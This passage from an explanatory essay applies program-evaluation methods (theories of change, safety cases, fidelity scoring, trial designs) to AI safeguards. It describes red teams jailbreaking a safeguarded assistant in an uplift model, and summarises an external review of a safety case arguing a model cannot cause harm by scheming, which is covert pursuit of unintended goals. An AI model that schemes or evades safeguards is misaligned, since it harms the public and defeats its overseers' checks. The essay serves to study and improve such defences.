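- A model that fails the substitute task would also fail the dangerous one.
- The evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do.

They list seven more for forecasts about future models. One is that milder warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does, and another is that the gap between the two will be long enough for someone to notice the signs.

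Barnett and Thiergart propose that a developer publish and justify each of its assumptions, and that outside experts review them. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. This rule is severe, because Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, especially for harm that a model might cause autonomously. A regulator unwilling to halt development could still require the list of assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart would let a developer withhold details that might alert attackers to new methods. Rogers makes a similar exception for advocacy campaigns whose opponents could exploit a published strategy.

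Companies have been slow to publish such lists. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company states the assumptions behind its "assurance processes", meaning the measures it would rely on to show that a model with dangerous abilities won't cause harm. Ten of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on this criterion. None of the twelve set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attempts to evade them may succeed, so no test result could show that the safeguards had failed. The scores cover only written policies and reflect one organization's view of good risk management, but whether a policy includes a measurable standard is not a matter of interpretation.

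*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators specify the causal pathway behind each harm, the points where they could intervene, and the evidence that would distinguish one causal account from another. Several broader frameworks for evaluating AI also begin with a theory of change.

### A worked safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed causal account of AI safeguards. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, checks users' identities, filters inputs and outputs, bans repeat offenders, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards) and fixes the weaknesses they find.

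The developer starts by measuring how much trouble these safeguards cause an attacker. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm. A paid red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests each member gets through and how long it takes. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Banning red-team members would disrupt the experiment, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account to their totals.

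The developer then puts these times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of serious attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, meaning the harm that the assistant adds.

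Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing people down. Suppose a novice needs answers to *r* requests, could put *Q* of them a day to an assistant without safeguards, and must spend *E(r)* days evading the safeguards to get them all answered. Then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In words, the novice reaches the same chance of success as an unhindered user, but *E(r)* days later.

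In an invented example of the model, ten people make an attempt each year, and a success causes $1 billion in damage. Half of them give up after 30 days and half after 60. Evading the safeguards doubles the time an attempt takes, so a person who persists for 60 days gets only as far as they would in 30 days without safeguards.

| | Success within 30 days | Success within 60 days | Average | Expected damage per year |
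|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.25% | $25 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 3% | $300 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 0.6% | $60 million |

The assistant adds $275 million a year in expected damage without safeguards and $35 million with them. The developer releases the safeguarded assistant only if the $35 million is below a limit set in advance. Every safeguard in this example can be beaten, but they still prevent most of the added harm because many people give up before beating them. The result therefore depends on a theory of how attackers respond, which a test of the filter's accuracy could not have provided.

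The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but they believe a developer can set each one cautiously enough to overstate the risk. One assumption is that novices will make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Another is that the number of attempts is fixed. If more people try because they hear about a capable assistant, the true uplift will be higher than the model's estimate unless the developer has allowed for them.

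Safeguards can also weaken after release, when far more people are looking for weaknesses and one of them may publish a jailbreak that anyone can use. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps red-teaming and promises to correct any dangerous trend within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In a simulation with example figures, the risk crossed the limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared, so a month was soon enough. A month would be much too late for harm that a novice could cause in days, a problem that Clymer and colleagues leave open.

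Nobody has reliable values for how many attempts attackers make or how patient they are, and much of the evidence in the example is expert judgment. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy and advise caution wherever a conclusion depends on its details. The model is probably most useful for comparing safeguards, since an error in the number of attempts or the damage per success changes every row of the table in the same proportion.

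### Causal chains and safety cases

The developer in this example presents its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the format to British nuclear regulation in 1965, and industries from aviation to healthcare have since adopted it. A safety case begins with a top-level claim, here that the assistant does not raise a certain risk above a set limit. Narrower claims support it, such as that the red team is at least as skilled as the novices it stands in for, and evidence supports each of them.

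Unlike a theory of change, which follows the order of events, a safety case is organized as an argument. The crisis-conversation chain shows how many people get help, but not whether 1,080 out of 10,000 is good enough. A safety case must establish whether it is, so it needs a limit on acceptable risk. It must also cover every route to the harm in question, while a theory of change may trace only the route the program's designers had in mind.

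Theories of change and safety cases also create different incentives. An evaluator who refutes a link in a theory of change has found something to fix, but a developer that refutes a claim in its own safety case may have to delay a product. A safety case for safeguards still needs to include a causal theory, and if that theory is wrong, even good testing cannot justify the conclusion.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a problem. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months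 on the case. They praised the tests but found little support for the premise that a model would need that much stealth. That premise relied on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. These cases show that ordinary checks can let through a single change that does enormous damage, although both were accidents and so don't prove that a saboteur would have escaped notice. A model that needs only one such change may not need much stealth. The reviewers recommended that the case state what observed behavior would invalidate it, which is the same kind of information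 as in the last column of the crisis table.

### Objections to causal chains

Critics complain that such chains are too linear, and real programs do contain feedback loops. To catch 99 percent of crises, the chatbot company would probably have to make its classifier more sensitive. It would then flag more harmless conversations too, and reviewers would fall behind. If the share of flags they opened in time dropped from 60 percent to below about 54.5 percent, fewer people would get help than before, despite the better classifier. Users might also learn that employees read flagged conversations and stop confiding in the chatbot.

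Rogers agrees that a single row of boxes is often too simple and recommends showing several causal paths, along with conditions outside the program's control. When a program must adapt as it runs, evaluators can keep a broad theory of how change happens and revise the plan of activities beneath it. This suits safeguards, which developers update often and attackers probe constantly. However, extra arrows make a theory harder to test. The World Bank warns that parts of many program theories are already untestable, and a diagram in which everything influences everything else rules out no result. A short chain is enough to find a bottleneck, as long as someone checks whether a change in one rate has changed the others.

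A harder objection is that people draw up the theory after the fact, to justify what they have already done. Feakins and colleagues make this objection to much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. AI developers tend to write the safety case once the model exists, when it is too late to change the training data or the design. The example by Clymer and colleagues is open to the same criticism, since its developer adds safeguards to a finished and dangerous assistant, although it keeps testing them after release.

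Evaluators accept theories written after a program has started. The World Bank, for example, lets them reconstruct a theory from documents and interviews. It also acknowledges that program theories are prone to confirmation bias, and asks evaluators to name rival explanations and collect data on them. This is sound as long as evaluators don't use the same data to form a theory and to test it. If the company studies last year's conversations and concludes that users accept help because a human noticed them, it needs to write down a prediction and then test it on new conversations.

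Finally, organizations ignore their theories of change once they have written them. *Theories of Change in Reality* (2024), a collection of short essays by evaluators, includes a chapter called "How to ensure no-one uses your theory of change". In her endorsement of the book, the evaluation scholar Nicoletta Stame criticizes organizations that have adopted the vocabulary but kept their old top-down habits, and describes a theory of change as an interactive process, not a product. Feakins and colleagues recall similar complaints from safety engineers about "paper safety", where a safety case is a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision, and "shelf-ware", which nobody consults after approval.

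This can happen at AI companies too. In one version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind promised that it "will" update its safety cases through red teaming and revised threat models. Stelling and colleagues found that in the next version, the company said only that it "may" do so if monitoring after release made an update seem necessary.

Rogers advises evaluators to use the theory throughout their work, both to choose what to measure and to organize the analysis, and to revise it when the program or their understanding of it changes. For a safeguard, a developer can also attach a consequence to each link, as Clymer and colleagues do with their one-month deadline. The chatbot company might decide in advance that if, for two weeks in a row, reviewers open fewer than half of the flags in time, it will hire more reviewers or pay an outside crisis service to take the overflow.

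## Fidelity of safeguards in use

A theory of change sets out the steps a safeguard depends on, and a company then has to check whether people carry them out. Otherwise it may mistake an implementation failure for a theory failure and abandon a sound idea. Evaluators call this a Type III error. It is an easy mistake to make with AI safeguards, because many of them rely on a busy person to read, check or approve something.

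### The parts of fidelity

Researchers used to list five elements of fidelity and disagreed about whether to measure all five or pick one. Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, reorganized the list by treating fidelity as adherence to the designers' plan and dividing adherence into four parts. Content is what the program delivers, such as a skill or a drug. Coverage is the share of eligible people who receive it. Frequency and duration are how often they receive it and for how long.

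Suppose a company requires an engineer to approve an AI agent's riskier actions and to spend an hour each week auditing the rest. Content is what the engineer does in a review. Coverage is the share of risky actions that reach an engineer, frequency is how many of the weekly audits take place, and duration is whether they last the full hour.

Evaluators who measure fidelity often find it lower than they hoped. In one study that Carroll and colleagues cite, staff at a residential program for teenagers with drug problems spent only about half the required time on the prescribed activities, according to their own logs. Low fidelity tends to go with weak results. For example, parents on a training course improved much more when the trainers followed the program closely. That association doesn't prove that fidelity caused the improvement, because trainers who follow the manual may also be better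 trainers.

Carroll and colleagues also describe four "moderators", which can raise or lower adherence:

- **Complexity.** People follow simple, specific plans more closely than elaborate or vague ones. In one study, family doctors were almost twice as likely to say they followed clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones.
- **Facilitation.** This covers manuals, training, monitoring and feedback. The designers of an exercise program for women with hip fractures watched the sessions and corrected the trainers, who went on to achieve high fidelity.
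- **Quality of delivery.** Staff can carry out every step and do it badly.
- **Participants' responsiveness.** People who find a program irrelevant are less likely to take part fully.

Later researchers have added to the list. *A rehabilitation intervention to improve recovery after delirium in older people* includes context and recruitment as moderators and cites a review of 20 studies that found the original framework effective for measuring fidelity.

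A company can use the moderators to choose a repair. If reviewers miss dangerous cases because their instructions say only to "escalate anything concerning", a clearer sentence may be enough. If the reviewers have stopped believing the alerts, the company has to reduce false alarms, because better instructions won't help.

### From a specification to a score

To score a safeguard, an evaluator breaks its specification into actions that leave a trace, marks the ones the safeguard can't work without, and decides in advance how to score each one. Sjöberg, Ramö Isgren and colleagues did this in *Associations between organizational readiness and implementation fidelity* (2026) for a digital form that Swedish maternity staff fill in during labor. The form has 32 items in seven sections. Where the manual says how often staff should record an item, the score was the percentage of expected entries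 they made. Items they had to record at least once scored 100 or 0. The researchers excluded items that apply only to some births, such as medication, from the total because a blank there may be correct. Before they began, they also named the sections on supportive care and shared decision-making as core.

They then scored 750 randomly chosen births at ten wards, 250 each at three, six and nine months after the form came into use. The total score fell over the nine months, but the score for the core sections did not. A manager would have needed both scores to see that the decline was limited to the other sections, because the total alone would have made the whole form seem to be failing.

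The same method works for an AI safeguard. For example, a hypothetical company lets an AI agent change its online shop's software, but an engineer must approve any change that affects payments. Last quarter the system labeled 1,000 changes as payment changes, and all of them eventually took effect.

| Component | Core? | Measure from the logs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system holds the change until someone approves it | Yes | Approval came before release | 99% |
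| The approver is independent | Yes | The approver is not the person who gave the agent the task | 97% |
| An engineer reads the whole change | Yes | Someone opened every altered file before release | 31% |
| The automatic tests run | No | A test record exists | 100% |
| The approver gives a reason | No | The reason box is not empty | 93% |

The average is 84 percent, but 690 of the 1,000 changes took effect before anyone had opened every altered file. The average is high because software performs some of the steps every time, which offsets the low score on the step that people often skip.

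A better summary is the share of changes that received every core component, which is between 27 and 31 percent. It can't exceed the lowest of the three core scores, 31 percent. If the failures never overlapped, they would affect 73 percent of changes (1 + 3 + 69), leaving 27 percent. *Evaluating the implementation fidelity to a successful nurse-led model (INTERCARE)*, a study of nursing homes, avoids the problem another way. It defines fidelity as meeting a set of minimum requirements for each core element, so a high score on one element can't compensate for a low score on another.

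These figures leave out coverage, because the logs contain only the changes that the system labeled. To estimate how many it missed, the company has to have someone read a random sample of unlabeled changes. If the sample suggests that another 250 changes affected payments, coverage is 80 percent (1,000 ÷ 1,250). In that case, at most 310 of the 1,250 eligible changes, or 25 percent, received the safeguard as specified.

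Logs take little effort to collect and cover every case. *Remote Symptom Monitoring Using Patient-Reported Outcomes in Patients With Chronic Kidney Disease* used automatic records to measure how many physicians used a monitoring system and to what extent they assessed patients' answers. Quality of delivery is harder to log, since an engineer can open a file without reading it. In *Implementation of a Self-Management Approach for Low Back Pain*, researchers sat in with 14 randomly selected physiotherapists and marked each item on a checklist as performed or not performed. The company could do the same with a few of its engineers. It could also plant some faulty changes that are blocked from taking effect and count how many the engineers catch.

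### The arithmetic of partial use

When people use a safeguard only some of the time, an experiment will underestimate its effect in the cases where they use it. A short calculation can correct for this under certain assumptions.

Suppose an online pharmacy uses an AI model to answer customers' questions about their medicines. The safeguard is a pharmacist's check of the answer before it goes out. The pharmacy randomly assigns 10,000 questions to the safeguard and 10,000 to a control group with no check. In the control group, 5.0 percent of customers are harmed, compared with 3.8 percent in the safeguard group, a reduction of 1.2 percentage points. But the pharmacists are busy and check only 60 percent of the answers assigned to them.

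If an unchecked answer gains nothing from its assignment, the whole reduction comes from the 60 percent. The effect where assignment led to a check is therefore

1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2.0 percentage points

In whole numbers, 120 fewer customers came to harm (500 − 380) and pharmacists checked 6,000 answers, so they prevented one case of harm for every 50 checks. Statisticians call the result the complier average causal effect. It rests on four assumptions:

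1. Chance decided which questions went to which group, so the groups were alike at the start.
2. Assignment affects harm only through the check. This would be false if answers waited in a queue for a check that never came, and customers took the wrong dose in the meantime.
3. Checking one answer does not affect the harm from another. This would be false if pharmacists learned of a recurring error and had it corrected for everyone.
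4. Nobody in the control group gets a check. If 10 percent did, the pharmacy would divide by the difference in use, which gives 1.2 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 2.4 points. It would also have to assume that no question gets a check only because it is in the control group.

The calculation adds no evidence, and it magnifies any uncertainty. If the plausible range for the 1.2 runs from 0.4 to 2.0, the range for the 2.0 runs from about 0.7 to 3.3. The result also applies only to the kind of question that pharmacists found time for. If the pharmacy hired more pharmacists, the other 40 percent of questions might benefit more or less than those did. The pharmacy should use the 1.2 to predict what the safeguard will achieve with the current staff.

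Dropping the unchecked answers and comparing the other 6,000 directly with the control group can give a misleading result. Researchers call this comparison a per-protocol analysis, while an intention-to-treat analysis compares all the answers by assigned group. The following figures, which fit the totals above, show how the error can arise.

| Group | Questions | Customers harmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
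| Safeguard group, checked | 6,000 | 90 | 1.5% |
| Safeguard group, not checked | 4,000 | 290 | 7.25% |
| Whole safeguard group | 10,000 | 380 | 3.8% |
| Control group | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% |

The direct comparison gives an effect of 3.5 points (5.0 − 1.5), which is 75 percent too high. The pharmacists checked the quick, simple questions and left the difficult ones, so the checked answers would have been safer than average even without the check. The control group still includes the difficult questions.

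The bias can also make the effect look too small. If pharmacists had chosen the most dangerous questions, the harm rate might have been 4.5 percent for checked answers and 2.75 percent for the rest. The total would still be 380 and the true effect on checked answers 2.0 points, but the direct comparison would show only 0.5 points.

A recent British trial shows how large this problem can be. Hill, Birkinshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, randomized 20 general practices, 19 of which took part, to work with or without CrossCover, a tool that advises clinicians on muscle, bone and joint pain. The article does not describe CrossCover as AI, but clinicians can ignore it as easily as an AI tool. Clinicians in the practices that had CrossCover used it for 365 of 4,268 eligible patients, or 8.6 percent.

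Across all patients in the practices with the tool, 34 percent received a painkiller prescription, slightly more than the 32 percent in the control practices. Among those 365 patients alone, the figure was 9 percent, so comparing only them with the control practices would make it look as if the tool cut prescribing by more than two thirds.

Only 6 percent of the patients for whom clinicians opened the tool had pain in several places, compared with 22 percent of all eligible patients in the same practices. Clinicians also seldom used the tool at follow-up appointments, where repeat prescriptions are probably common. Hill and colleagues also note that the tool offered little guidance on which painkiller to choose, so it is unlikely to have caused such a large drop.

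Their main result has a similar weakness. Reviewers found poor care in 2 of 60 records from patients for whom clinicians had used the tool and in 15 of 60 control records. In the first group, however, they counted poor care only at appointments where the clinician had opened the tool. When they counted every appointment, they found it in 8 of the 60 records. Hill and colleagues found that care at appointments without the tool was about as good as in the control practices. This is some evidence that the practices were alike, but it doesn't rule out that clinicians opened the tool in easier cases.

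Dividing the difference between groups by the rate of use doesn't give a valid estimate of the tool's effect in this trial. Clinicians recorded advice on exercise and self-management for 28.5 percent of patients in the practices with the tool and 17.0 percent in the others, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. Dividing that by the rate of use, 0.086, gives an effect of more than 130 percentage points, which is impossible. At least one assumption must have failed, or chance must have made the groups unequal, which can easily happen with only 19 practices. In the practices with the tool, about 23 percent of patients for whom nobody opened it received advice, which is still more than in the control practices. The training that came with the tool may have changed how clinicians worked without it, or these practices may already have recorded more advice.

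### Fidelity data from AI in health care

Health care has more published data on how people use decision-support software than AI safety does. SupportPrim, a Norwegian tool, uses AI to help physiotherapists treat muscle and joint pain. It compares a new patient with earlier ones and displays the three most similar patients who did well, so that the physiotherapist and patient can choose a treatment together.

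*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) includes a randomized trial of SupportPrim with 724 adults. After 12 weeks, 55.4 percent of patients reported feeling better with the tool, compared with 54.8 percent without it. On a measure of everyday function, 59.7 percent improved with the tool and 70.3 percent without it, a gap smaller than the trial's threshold for clinical importance. Fidelity was low, so the trial can't show whether the idea behind the tool is wrong or physiotherapists hardly tried it.

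Jain and colleagues also cite what they call a process evaluation, *Acceptance and use of a clinical decision support system* (Granviken, Meisingset and colleagues, 2023), which was done before the trial. The researchers interviewed four physiotherapists and twelve of their patients. Both groups liked the tool, but the physiotherapists tended to use it to support treatments they had already chosen, and some patients never saw the screen with the similar cases. Granviken and colleagues suggest that the tool had too few earlier patients to draw on (105) or that the physiotherapists needed more training than some written material, videos and a one-hour meeting. Interviews with four physiotherapists can suggest why fidelity was low in the later trial but can't measure how low it was.

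This pattern would be hard to detect from logs, because a physiotherapist who opens every screen and then prescribes the usual exercises has followed the procedure without using the comparison with earlier patients. Evaluators could ask physiotherapists which treatment they intend to give before showing them the similar cases, and ask again afterwards. If a company's reviewers normally see an AI model's verdict on a case before giving their own, the company could likewise ask for their verdict both before and after they see the model's.

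*Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 randomized trials of software that helps clinicians prescribe safely for kidney patients. Most of the systems followed fixed rules, and a minority used AI. In the five trials that gave figures, clinicians' adherence ranged from 17 to 74 percent. Two other trials described engagement only in words, and four did not report adherence. The reasons for low adherence included too many alerts, lack of time and uncertainty about how the system worked.

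If a system's advice prevents an error in one of every ten cases where clinicians follow it, the same software would prevent 74 errors per 1,000 cases at 74 percent adherence and 17 at 17 percent. Adherence is probably not the only reason the trials' results varied, since the trials also covered different drugs, patients and types of alert. But a hospital that knows only the software's accuracy can't tell which of these results to expect.

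Higher adherence to advice isn't always better. Jain and colleagues point out that clinicians may reject a recommendation because of a patient's wishes, another illness or information the model lacks, and they want evaluators to record the reasons. A safeguard's specification should state whether staff must obey an alert or only consider it. A reviewer who reads a false alarm and dismisses it has used the safeguard correctly, but a score based on obedience would count that as a failure.

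*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where following every recommendation would have been dangerous. The tool, AIFYA, uses a language model based on GPT-4 to advise staff in Kenyan newborn units, and links each recommendation to the relevant page of the national guidelines. Specialists reviewed its recommendations in 118 scenarios and rated 75 percent correct, 15 percent partially correct and 10 percent incorrect.

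AIFYA requires clinicians to accept, modify or reject each recommendation and logs their choice. The researchers could have used this log to measure how often clinicians caught the wrong advice, but they did not assess whether clinicians accepted or acted on the recommendations. They measured adherence to a checklist of essential newborn care, which is an outcome the tool is supposed to improve, not a measure of how clinicians used it.

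The odds that staff followed the checklist rose by 5 percent a month. At that rate, the odds would rise by 55 percent over nine months (1.05⁹ = 1.55). A hypothetical unit that started out following the checklist in 60 percent of cases would then follow it in about 70 percent.

But the study had no control group, and Kuria and colleagues say they can't attribute the trend to AIFYA. Staff may have improved because they knew researchers were watching, or care may have been improving anyway. The training for AIFYA also included a refresher course on the guidelines, which might have raised adherence on its own. The article also gives inconsistent figures for the number of cases (550 or 532) and facilities (two, three or four).

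### When the intervention changes

The AIFYA team used the errors found in the specialists' review to refine the tool's dosing calculations and safety checks. This was sensible, but the reviewers' 75 percent figure no longer applied to the tool that staff would use.

In most fields, fidelity problems arise when people depart from a fixed plan. With AI, they can arise even when staff follow the plan exactly, because the developer may update the model, tighten a filter or change a setting. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running human uplift studies, identified nine methodological challenges, and rated how specific each was to large language models. Only intervention fidelity received the top rating, "LLM-native", which means that the challenge stems from properties of these systems and has little or no precedent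 in earlier trials.

One interviewee said a model began refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. The provider had updated the model under the same name, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If this happens unnoticed during a three-month study, participants in the first and last weeks use different versions of the model.

How much an update during a study distorts the results depends on which participants receive it. Suppose access to a model raises participants' scores by 10 points before an update and by 2 points after it, and half of the participants work before the update and half after. The study's average gain will be 6 points, which is true of neither version. If the update reached everyone at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing service over that period. Paskov and colleagues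 warn of a worse problem when participants use different versions at the same time. For example, if a company tests two wordings of a safety warning and an update reaches only the users who see one of them, the company can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the update.

The top rating from Paskov and colleagues is a little too strong, though they describe their ratings as a guide to interpretation, not an objective classification. Makers of ordinary software also change their products during trials, and medical researchers already report such changes. Hill and colleagues state that CrossCover had no software updates, bug fixes or content changes during their trial. Researchers studying a commercial language model, though, may have no way to know whether the same is true, because the provider controls the model and may not announce an update. Even a small change can alter answers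 to questions nobody thought to test.

The reported remedy is a versioned snapshot of the model, which the provider labels with an identifier and promises to keep available for the length of the study. The identifier has to cover the whole configuration, since a new filter can change the answers even if the model stays the same. If a version is too sensitive to release publicly, researchers could use it in a secure setting. All this depends on the provider's cooperation, and outside researchers may also want a way to verify that the version is unchanged.

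Researchers without a snapshot of the model can still record the date and reported version with every interaction and ask the model the same test questions each day. A sudden rise in refusals would show that something had changed and roughly when, although the researchers still wouldn't have the old version.

Snapshots are less suitable for evaluating safeguards in daily use. If someone publishes a way around a filter in the middle of a study, the developer should fix it at once rather than leave users exposed to keep the results clean. Evaluators then have to treat updating as part of the program. The specification might require the developer to fix a serious weakness within three days and rerun a standard set of tests before releasing the fix, and evaluators can check whether it did both. Their results would apply to that way of maintaining the filter rather than to one version of it.

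### Strict fidelity or local adaptation

People who use a safeguard change it too. Carroll and colleagues describe a long-running dispute about whether staff should adapt programs. Supporters argue that programs succeed when staff fit them to local needs. Critics reply that this case is exaggerated, at least for programs where no evidence supports the changes. A middle view is that staff may change anything except the essential components.

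Many researchers now build that compromise into their measurements. *Implementation fidelity in a complex intervention promoting psychosocial well-being following stroke* counts flexible delivery as complete adherence to content, as long as staff deliver the core components. *A modified theoretical framework to assess implementation fidelity* revises Carroll and colleagues' framework to suit public health programs that are meant to adapt as they run.

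Designing a procedure locally doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. At a private hospital in Sydney, surgical teams agreed among themselves on the steps of care before, during and after each operation, and could remove steps they found impractical. Pagano, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Conducting rigorous implementation evaluations in real word settings*, then counted how many of the intended steps each patient received. Compared with two years earlier, care had moved closer to the plan in only two of the four types of surgery they audited. However, they checked just 30 patients per type of surgery each year and had no control group.

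The compromise also requires someone to know which components are essential. In the Swedish maternity study, three of the researchers chose the core sections, mainly because these covered matters that staff had not previously recorded systematically. Trainers gave those sections extra attention, which may be why staff kept filling them in. The study doesn't show that the core sections matter more to mothers and babies than the sections staff neglected.

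Carroll and colleagues would prefer to identify essential components by comparing outcomes across studies in which staff delivered different parts of a program. They conclude that if nobody knows which parts are essential, staff need to deliver the whole program. This strongly supports keeping every component of safeguards against the gravest harms, because there are no past outcomes to compare. A developer can partly make up for the missing outcomes by having a red team attack the system with one component switched off at a time. If attacks succeed about as often without a particular filter, the filter may be unnecessary, at least against attackers like the red team.

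The case for strictness is even stronger when someone is trying to defeat the safeguard. Suppose a developer sells access to a model through five cloud platforms, and one relaxes the identity check to suit its customers. Attackers can all move to that platform, so high fidelity at the other four gives very little protection.

There is more room to adapt a safeguard when it helps people who want the help. The chatbot company that offers counseling to users in crisis would have good reason to reword its offer for each country. Insisting on the original design can even lower fidelity. If a hospital must keep every alert in its prescribing system, including trivial ones, its doctors may learn to dismiss them all, as reports of alert fatigue in the kidney trials suggest.

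Whoever adapts a safeguard should record what changed, when and why, and score later cases against both the original specification and the new one. Suppose the company with the coding agent decides that engineers may skip automatically generated files. Its reading score might rise from 31 to 70 percent even though the engineers are reading as much as before. With both scores, managers can see that the increase came from the new rule, and if payment errors increase later, they can go back to the files it exempted.

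## Estimating outcomes against a counterfactual

Even if engineers read every payment change in full, the company with the coding agent still doesn't know whether fewer payments go wrong as a result. To find out, it needs an outcome evaluation, which HM Treasury calls an impact evaluation. Evaluators estimate an average effect over many cases, using a comparison group to represent the counterfactual.

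A warning's estimated effect depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that 6 percent of a chatbot's users follow dangerous medical advice when they see no warning, 4.5 percent when they see a line of small print, and 4 percent when they see a pop-up. The pop-up lowers the rate by 2 percentage points compared with no warning, but by only half a point compared with the small print. A company that already has the small print should use the half-point estimate to decide whether to adopt the pop-up.

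### Where the comparison group comes from

An individually randomized trial randomly assigns each person or case to receive the program or not. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar even in ways nobody thought to measure. The design works poorly when participants influence one another. If half of an office gets an AI assistant, those employees may share AI-written templates with colleagues who don't have one, which will shrink the difference between the groups.

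Evaluators can avoid much of this by randomizing whole teams, schools or hospitals, which they call clusters. They then need a larger study, because people in the same team tend to resemble each other and each additional member adds less information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 40 teams of 25 and a *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect is 2.2, so 1,000 employees supply about as much information as 455 individually randomized ones. With ten teams of 100, the same 1,000 employees supply as much as 168. Adding teams helps far more than enlarging them.

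In a staggered rollout, every group eventually gets the program, and the groups still waiting serve as the comparison. If the order is random, the study is called a stepped-wedge trial. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the protocol for such a trial in four hospitals. The design suits a program that staff would be unwilling to withhold from anyone permanently. But because more groups have the program in later months, an improvement that would have happened anyway can be mistaken for an effect of the program. Analysts therefore have to compare groups within the same month, which is hard with only a few groups.

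Companies often release products in stages already. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called these staged releases an underused opportunity, since researchers could get a comparison group with little extra effort. The comparison works if server capacity or geography determines who gets the product first. If the company starts with its most eager customers, later customers are a poor guide to how the first ones would have done without the product.

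Where evaluators can't randomize, they can use a quasi-experiment. In a difference-in-differences study, they compare the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose a law firm introduces an AI contract checker in Leeds but not in Cardiff. Errors per 100 contracts fall from 10 to 6 in Leeds and from 9 to 8 in Cardiff. Based on the Leeds figures alone, the checker appears to prevent four errors per 100 contracts, but the difference-in-differences estimate is three (4 − 1). That estimate is right only if errors in Leeds would have fallen by one without the checker, as they did in Cardiff.

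A regression discontinuity study compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. If a company sends every account with a risk score of 80 or more to a human reviewer, accounts that score 79 and 80 should be almost alike apart from the review. A sudden drop in later abuse at 80 suggests that reviews work, at least for accounts near the cutoff. The comparison fails if users learn how to keep their scores at 79. A third design relies on an instrument, something that changes how much people use a program but affects the outcome in no other way. Brief, unpredictable outages of an AI tool might qualify, if they disrupt nothing else.

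### Matching the design to the risk

Individual randomization is usually the best way to test safeguards that help willing users, such as warnings or offers of counseling. The company can randomize users inside the product and, if withholding help would be wrong, compare two versions of the safeguard.

Randomly assigning accounts can give badly misleading results when testing safeguards against attackers. Suppose 200 attackers use a service, and the company applies a strict new filter to a random half of all accounts. The 100 attackers who encounter the filter all move to unfiltered accounts. The company then records no misuse on filtered accounts and concludes that the filter stops all misuse, although total misuse hasn't fallen. A better test is to have a red team attack two complete versions of the service, one with the filter and one without. After release, the company can also track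 misuse across the whole service over a long period, as Campbell did with traffic deaths.

A workplace deployment calls for cluster randomization or a staggered rollout, because colleagues share methods and managers can't easily give people at adjacent desks different procedures. For a misuse risk, researchers can run a human uplift study on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. The study estimates how much the model helps, but not how many people will try to cause harm.

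### Standards for trials of AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out five principles for judging such studies.

| Principle | What a reader should ask | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the measure capture what the researchers mean to study? | A study of writing quality scores only grammar |
| Internal validity | Did access to AI cause the difference? | Members of the control group secretly use a chatbot |
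| External validity | Which people, tasks and settings does the result apply to? | Researchers apply results from short exercises to projects that take days |
| Statistical conclusion validity | Is there an effect, and how precise is the estimate? | A study tests 12 outcomes and makes no allowance for lucky results |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can other people check and repeat the work? | The article doesn't name the model version |

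Strength on one principle can't make up for weakness on another. Even a flawless experiment will give a trustworthy estimate of the wrong outcome if its measure is badly chosen.

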